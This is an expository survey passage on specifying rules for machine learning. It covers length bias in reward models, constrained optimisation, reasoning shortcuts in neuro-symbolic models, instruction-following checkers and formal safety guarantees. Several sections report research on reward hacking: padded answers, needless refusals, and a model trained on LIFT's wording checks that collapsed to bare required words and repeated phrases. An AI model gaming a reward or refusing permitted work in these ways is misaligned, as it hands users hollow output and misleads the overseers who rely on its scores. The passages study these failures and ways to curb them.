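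The most direct remedy is to subtract a length penalty of 0.405 per 100 words from the reward. In real data, however, longer answers also tend to be more complete. If raters prefer answers that are 100 words longer 70 per cent of the time overall, the reward difference is 0.847, and a penalty that removed all of it would also lower the reward for useful detail.

Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two heads to the comparisons and penalizes correlation between the quality head's score and length. Developers then keep only the quality head. This lets the model learn the size of the length effect, but it also has trouble separating length from completeness, because a quality head that can't correlate with length can't fully reward completeness.

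Counterfactual pairs separate the two effects. Someone rewrites an answer to make it longer, or removes its headings and bullet points, without changing the content. Training then treats the two versions as a tie, with the loss

−½ ln sigmoid(d) − ½ ln sigmoid(−d)

where d is the difference between their scores. This loss is lowest when d is zero. Like other data augmentation, this teaches the invariance only for the kinds of rewriting in the training set. If the rewriting accidentally removes a useful example, it also teaches the model that the example was worthless.

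A more expressive reward model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model for three rounds against each type of reward and compared its answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. The length-controlled figures estimate what its win rate would be if longer answers had no advantage.

| Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
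| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate at both sizes, but its advantage disappeared once the evaluation controlled for length. The paper's claim of better downstream performance therefore depends on win rates that are not adjusted for length.

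### Limits on several rewards

Developers sometimes want to limit one quality rather than trade it off against others. They can train separate reward models for, say, helpfulness and harm, then optimise for the most helpful behaviour whose average harm score stays below a threshold ε. A fixed weighted sum of the two scores may be unable to express this limit.

Suppose a language model can give a risky answer with helpfulness 1 and harm 0.5, or a safe one with helpfulness 0.6 and no harm. If the average harm must not exceed 0.1, the best policy gives the risky answer 20 per cent of the time. With a fixed weight w on harm, the risky answer scores 1 − 0.5w and the safe one 0.6, so training favours the risky answer every time if w is below 0.8 and the safe answer every time if w is above it.

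Constrained optimisation learns the weight, called a multiplier, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(average harm − ε))

Here α is a small step size. The multiplier rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, so in this example it settles around 0.8 and the average policy approaches the right mix. With more reward models, each limit has its own multiplier. This resembles the augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed networks, and the guarantee is similarly limited. It covers only the average of the harm model's scores, so individual answers can still be harmful, and the scores themselves may be wrong.

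*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier to limit reward hacking. The researchers compare a language model's answers before and after preference training and fit a reward that explains the change. A second network splits this reward into many features, and the researchers flag those whose contribution to known examples of hacking is more than two standard deviations above its typical level. Training then maximises the rest of the reward while limiting the flagged part to between 10 and 20 per cent of its original average. The researchers also tried subtracting the flagged part with a fixed weight, but the weight requires tuning and the penalty continues after the problem has gone.

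The tests covered padded answers, needless refusals and an artificial case of over-optimisation. The flagged features identified hacked answers with a precision above 90 per cent, and the fixes reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3 per cent of the original. The method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it can't limit one that nobody has noticed.

### Unfamiliar prompts and strong optimisation

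If a reward model's form guarantees antisymmetry and transitivity, they hold for every prompt, even if the model gives its highest score to gibberish. Invariance to length is learned from training examples, so it can weaken on unfamiliar prompts. Agreement with unanimous preferences can weaken in the same way, even if the model's ranking matched all of them in the training data.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes how strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's data, where surface features can dominate the score. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on labelled comparisons may not match its usefulness for choosing among many answers or for reinforcement learning. A higher RewardBench score is therefore limited evidence that a constraint will help in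 training.

A consistency penalty can also reward making some answers worse. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to treat a harmful request the same way however it is worded. An obvious penalty is the squared difference between the failure rates on two versions of a request. If the model fails 10 per cent of the time on a multiple-choice version and 50 per cent on an open-ended one, this penalty pushes the first rate up as well as the second one down. It would be zero if the model failed 30 per cent of the time on both. Similarly, a network can satisfy an if-then rule by making its premise false.

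The method fixes this by holding the multiple-choice result constant in the penalty, so that only the open-ended behaviour changes. Software can check multiple-choice answers reliably, while a learned judge scores the open-ended ones. The penalty also discourages open-ended scores that are higher than the reliable result, since these may come from fooling the judge. In tests on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the method improved group accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt by 12.71 per cent and consistency on unfamiliar ones by 33.49 per cent. It constrains the language model and leaves the judge unchanged, so it needs a checkable version of each training request.

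## Why rules outside physics are hard to specify

Rules outside physics range from exact to barely defined. Developers can guarantee that the order of two answers makes no difference, but they can only approximate a rule against padding, because no formula separates padding from useful detail.

Some rules outside physics are as exact as any physical law. Debits must equal credits to the penny, a compiler can prove that a program never adds a number to a list, and a chess program can list every legal move. These rules are exact because people defined the things they refer to, but following them doesn't guarantee a good result. The books still balance if a clerk records the cost of a holiday as office equipment. A sorting function that returns its input unchanged has the correct type, and a legal chess move can lose the game.

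Traffic law is less exact. A driver must stop at a red light, unless a police officer waves the car through or, in many countries, the vehicle is an ambulance on a call. Courts have to decide what terms such as "reasonable care" require. The instruction "be helpful" has no agreed test. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly describe truthfulness and safety as properties that no simple algorithm can define.

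| Rule | How software measures it | Exceptions | How to check the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy is conserved | Instruments | None in an isolated system | Experiments |
| Debits equal credits | The ledger | None | True by definition |
| Stop at a red light | A camera and a trained detector | Several, some of them rare | Ask lawmakers and courts |
| Be helpful | People's judgements | No agreed list | Ask people, who may disagree |

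The laws of physics use variables that instruments can measure, and their exceptions are few and usually understood, like friction in a pendulum. Experiments confirmed the conservation of energy long before anyone trained a network on it, so a developer who finds a large violation can usually conclude that the model is wrong. But if a reward model and a rater disagree about whether an answer is helpful, either could be wrong, and no instrument can measure helpfulness to settle the question.

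Physical rules lose part of this advantage when the input is video, because software has to infer speed and mass from pixels. The same problem affects any rule about things a network must first recognise.

### Confusing a pedestrian with a red light

Suppose a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present. A network predicts from a camera image whether each of these two concepts applies, and fixed logic converts these predictions into "stop" or "go". The training data usually record only the correct decision, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

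Marconato, Vergari and colleagues point out in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) that such a network can classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so it never breaks the rule and training has no error to correct. They call this a reasoning shortcut. The network fits the training data as well as possible but gives its concepts the wrong meanings.

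The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. An ambulance in an emergency may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the way. An ambulance using the faulty network would register a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would apply only to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian. But if the original rule never changes, the shortcut affects only the car's explanations of its decisions, not the decisions themselves.

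Shortcuts can be counted. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. A way of reading images, α, fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

There are four combinations of light and pedestrian. The network must report "neither" correctly, because the car may go only in that case. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report any of the three for each of them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. The table repeats the count under other conditions.

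| Training conditions | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions labelled, all four combinations present | 27 | 26 |
| The same, but no image has both a red light and a pedestrian | 36 | 35 |
| All four combinations, pedestrians labelled as well | 4 | 3 |
| All four combinations, light and pedestrian processed separately | 1 | 0 |

These numbers reflect the four causes that Marconato and colleagues identify. The rule allows several combinations to produce the same decision, the data may omit some combinations, the training objective rewards only the decision, and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong reading. Under the three shortcuts that remain after pedestrians are labelled, the network misreads the light only when a pedestrian is present. The ambulance has to stop then anyway, so labelling pedestrians alone would be enough to make it safe.

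More data of the same kind may not prevent shortcuts. In one study, researchers trained models on two simple tasks: adding two handwritten digits and finding whether the sum of three bits is odd. The training data included every combination of digits or bits. The researchers used three methods, including semantic loss, and kept 30 models per method and task that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these models had learned a shortcut, but none did when the models processed each digit or bit separately.

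Processing the digits separately was no longer enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models scored between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits themselves.

### What the remedies cost

Marconato and colleagues also ran a test on a real driving dataset with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, using a logic layer that guarantees compliance with the rules. Results are F1 scores out of 100.

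| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic layer, actions labelled | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with a penalty that spreads predictions across concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Logic layer, actions and concepts labelled | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Linear layer in place of logic, actions and concepts labelled | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training with concept labels greatly improved concept predictions but made action predictions slightly less accurate. The last model, which had no logical rules, scored better on both measures than the logic layer trained with the same kinds of label. The logic therefore guaranteed compliance but did not improve accuracy. A concept score near 60 is still poor, partly because many images that justified a left turn had incorrect concept labels.

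In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025). With 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is about 2.1 million combinations, although the rules exclude some of them. The paper, an overview titled *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, also compares less demanding remedies.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
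|---|---|---|
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | A handful of labels per concept | Concepts that don't form distinct groups |
| Train on a second task with the same concepts | Labels for that task | Shortcuts that suit both tasks |
| Add another rule | An expert who knows a true rule that separates the concepts | Tasks such as addition, where the rule is already complete |
| Process each object separately | A way to isolate objects, such as boxes drawn around them | Images that are hard to divide |
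| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | No labels, but a larger network | Concepts that have swapped names |

It is hard to choose a second task that rules out every shortcut. Suppose a network learns both the sum and the product of the digits in two training images, one showing 4 and 5 and the other 3 and 2. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gets all four results right, although the overview claims that learning both tasks rules out every shortcut in this example. In the 2023 experiments, which used three pairs of digits, training on both tasks did lead to almost perfect recognition of the digits.

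When no remedy is feasible, users can at least learn which of a model's concepts are unreliable. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) aims to show this by training several networks that all obey the rule and encouraging them to learn different concepts. If the networks agree on green lights but not on pedestrians, users know not to trust the pedestrian concept, and annotators know to label pedestrians first. The overview reports that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice.

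### A checker that tests only wording

Developers can avoid the grounding problem by choosing rules that ordinary code can check, such as "use the word 'tournament' at least three times". But such a rule usually covers only a small part of what they want, and training a model to follow it can make the output worse in other respects.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on IFTrain, a public set of requests whose rules mostly concern wording and format. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 1/256 if it didn't, whether or not it did what the user had asked. The median length of answers to held-out requests fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. Some answers with high rewards contained only the required words. Later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated many times.

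By step 390, 38 per cent of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. Half of all answers had 18 words or fewer, so at least 12 per cent of answers were that short but scored below 0.8. Successful exploitation of the checker therefore does not explain the whole collapse.

The researchers also trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model writes a document on a given topic and another language model judges whether each section contains the required content. Median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words. Only the IFTrain model's answers collapsed in length, although the absolute lengths aren't comparable because a document needs more words than most chat replies.

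LIFT-Train also ties each rule to a particular section, but this probably isn't what prevented the collapse, because a version whose rules applied to the whole answer didn't collapse either. Goldstein and colleagues credit the content checks. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the cause.

Tying rules to sections made the judge more accurate, but it still missed more than half of the failures. Of the 78 test passages that human annotators had rejected, the judge wrongly accepted 68 when given the whole document and 45 when given only the relevant part. The model being trained didn't exploit this weakness within 390 steps, but that could change with a longer run or a more capable model.

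Content checks also did little to improve general instruction following. On AdvancedIF, an outside test with criteria written by experts, the original model scored 39.2 per cent. Training on IFTrain lowered the score to 37.4, and training on LIFT-Train raised it only to 40.1.

Law and medicine have a related problem, because no program can check a legal argument the way it can check a calculation. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer, from 7 to 31 per cent.

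In their remedy, a small language model reads the reasoning and lists the options judged correct in it. Training penalises a response if this list doesn't match the final answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear judgements to list. The small model can't reliably detect contradictions unless the judgements are explicit, so an earlier training stage rewards discussing the options one at a time. On the legal questions, the full method raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent from 45.0 to 54.4 per cent, although accuracy alone fell from 58.5 to 56.4 per cent. Consistency is still only a proxy for sound legal reasoning, since 840 of the 922 wrong answers after training were consistent with the reasoning that led to them.

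### Rules that conflict or depend on context

Even rules that code can check exactly may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a request sets a limit of 50 words and asks for five steps that take 20 words each to explain. If training penalises the squared excess over 50 words and the squared shortfall below 100 with equal weights, the best length is 75 words, which breaks both rules. Giving the word limit strict priority produces a 50-word answer, which is only long enough for two and a half steps. If both rules are hard constraints, no answer is permitted. A projection then has no point to move to, and the layer from Ahmed and colleagues, which divides by the total probability of the permitted answers, would divide by zero.

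Soft weights also allow many small benefits to outweigh a serious violation. If a near miss with a pedestrian subtracts 100 points and each minute of delay subtracts 1, a car will accept a near miss to save two hours. Strict priority prevents this trade, but if any reduction in risk to pedestrians outranks any delay, the car never drives, because driving always adds some risk. Designers can treat risks below a threshold as zero, but someone has to choose the threshold, which takes the same judgement as choosing a weight. When people disagree about priorities, combining their views runs into the voting problems described in the previous section.

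Rules are also hard to specify because they depend on context. Each exception to a traffic rule gives a self-driving car something else to recognise, such as a police officer's hand signal, and training data may contain few examples of it. A rule also needs a scope. "Write a paragraph in French" and "write section 2.1 in French" are different requirements, and rules for the whole answer appear to be harder to follow. On LIFT's benchmark, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each rule applied to one section and 0.71 when rules applied to the whole response, even though the whole-response tasks had far fewer rules.

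Writing large sets of compatible rules is difficult too. LIFT's software avoids some contradictions within each type of rule but doesn't check all of a task's rules against one another. One published example requires a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times. When the researchers had a language model reword the requests to sound more natural, it sometimes applied the rules to the request itself and wrote it in German or in capital letters.

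### Proofs against a formal specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using explicit rules. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

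For a factory robot arm, the specification might limit its speed to 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within a metre. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of events in the world model leads to the arm exceeding that limit while a person is that close. This is a much stronger result than a good test score because it covers untested situations.

A robot arm can obey a speed limit and still trap someone's hand against a table. Proving that the arm obeys the limit won't reveal that the designers forgot to rule this out. A broader rule such as "do not harm anyone" covers the trapped hand, but the designers then have to define harm in terms that software can evaluate. This is hard for physical injury and much harder for deception or manipulation.

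The other main objection is that the world model has to account for how people react to the system. For example, a worker who trusts the guarantee may stand closer to the arm. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods.

Supporters reply that a guarantee can bound the probability of harm without promising certainty. A world model can also be deliberately cautious. If it assumes that a person may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, someone 3 metres away needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach the arm. The arm is safe if it can stop within that time, so the model doesn't need to predict what the person wants. This works well for collisions, where physics limits how fast a person can move. It doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because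 no comparable limit is known on how much a conversation can change someone's beliefs.

Another reply is to start with narrow uses. The British research agency ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's intended applications included well-defined tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where voltages and loads are measurable and engineers already work with written limits.

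Such a guarantee requires, among other things, ruling out reasoning shortcuts. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues describes two tools that check a set of rules for shortcuts before training. One estimates how many the rules allow, and the other, published in 2026, can prove that there are none. Both need a person to list the relevant concepts first, so they can't reveal a harm missing from the list. The overview still describes preventing shortcuts without expensive labels as an open problem.

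### Learning the rules from examples or text

If people can't write a rule down, software could try to infer it from examples of acceptable behaviour, but several rules usually fit the same examples. Recordings of ordinary drivers at red lights support "always stop" and "stop unless this is an emergency" equally well. Examples of good behaviour also don't distinguish what is forbidden from what nobody happened to do. If no recorded driver reversed out of a blocked road, a learned rule might prohibit doing so.

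Learning the rule and its concepts together makes shortcuts more common. In the traffic example with all four combinations present, the fixed rule allowed 27 ways of reading the images. If the rule is learned too, the network can report "neither" as any of the four combinations, as long as it reports the "stop" cases using only the other three. That raises the number of readings to 4 × 27 = 108. Some of them only rename the concepts, which a person could correct afterwards, but others merge a red light with a pedestrian.

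The overview illustrates the consequence with a model that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network given the correct rule can still learn to misidentify digits, but in the example it handles the missing pairs correctly. A network that learns both the digits and the rule can fit the training data perfectly but still fail on those pairs. Concept labels help less when the rule is learned than when it is fixed, because a network can recognise every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

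Learning a rule from data also removes much of the reason for using a constraint. Conservation of energy is useful on unfamiliar inputs because the evidence for it doesn't come from the model's training data. A rule inferred from that same data has the same gaps, and wherever a gap has made the rule wrong, enforcing it strictly guarantees an error.

Expert text avoids part of this problem, because a highway code mentions ambulances even if the recordings contain none. Language models can translate some descriptions into logic, but Bortolotti and colleagues found that a mistranslated rule can exclude nearly every valid answer. Their tests also used descriptions that were meant to have precise translations, unlike "drive with reasonable care".

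The translated rule still refers to concepts that a network must recognise. Labelling these concepts with large pretrained models takes little effort, but the overview warns that the models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts. Learned rules are therefore most practical as candidates for an expert to review. The review is much easier if the software shows cases the rule would forbid, since an expert who sees that the rule would hold an ambulance at a red light can recognise the missing exception without reading any logic.
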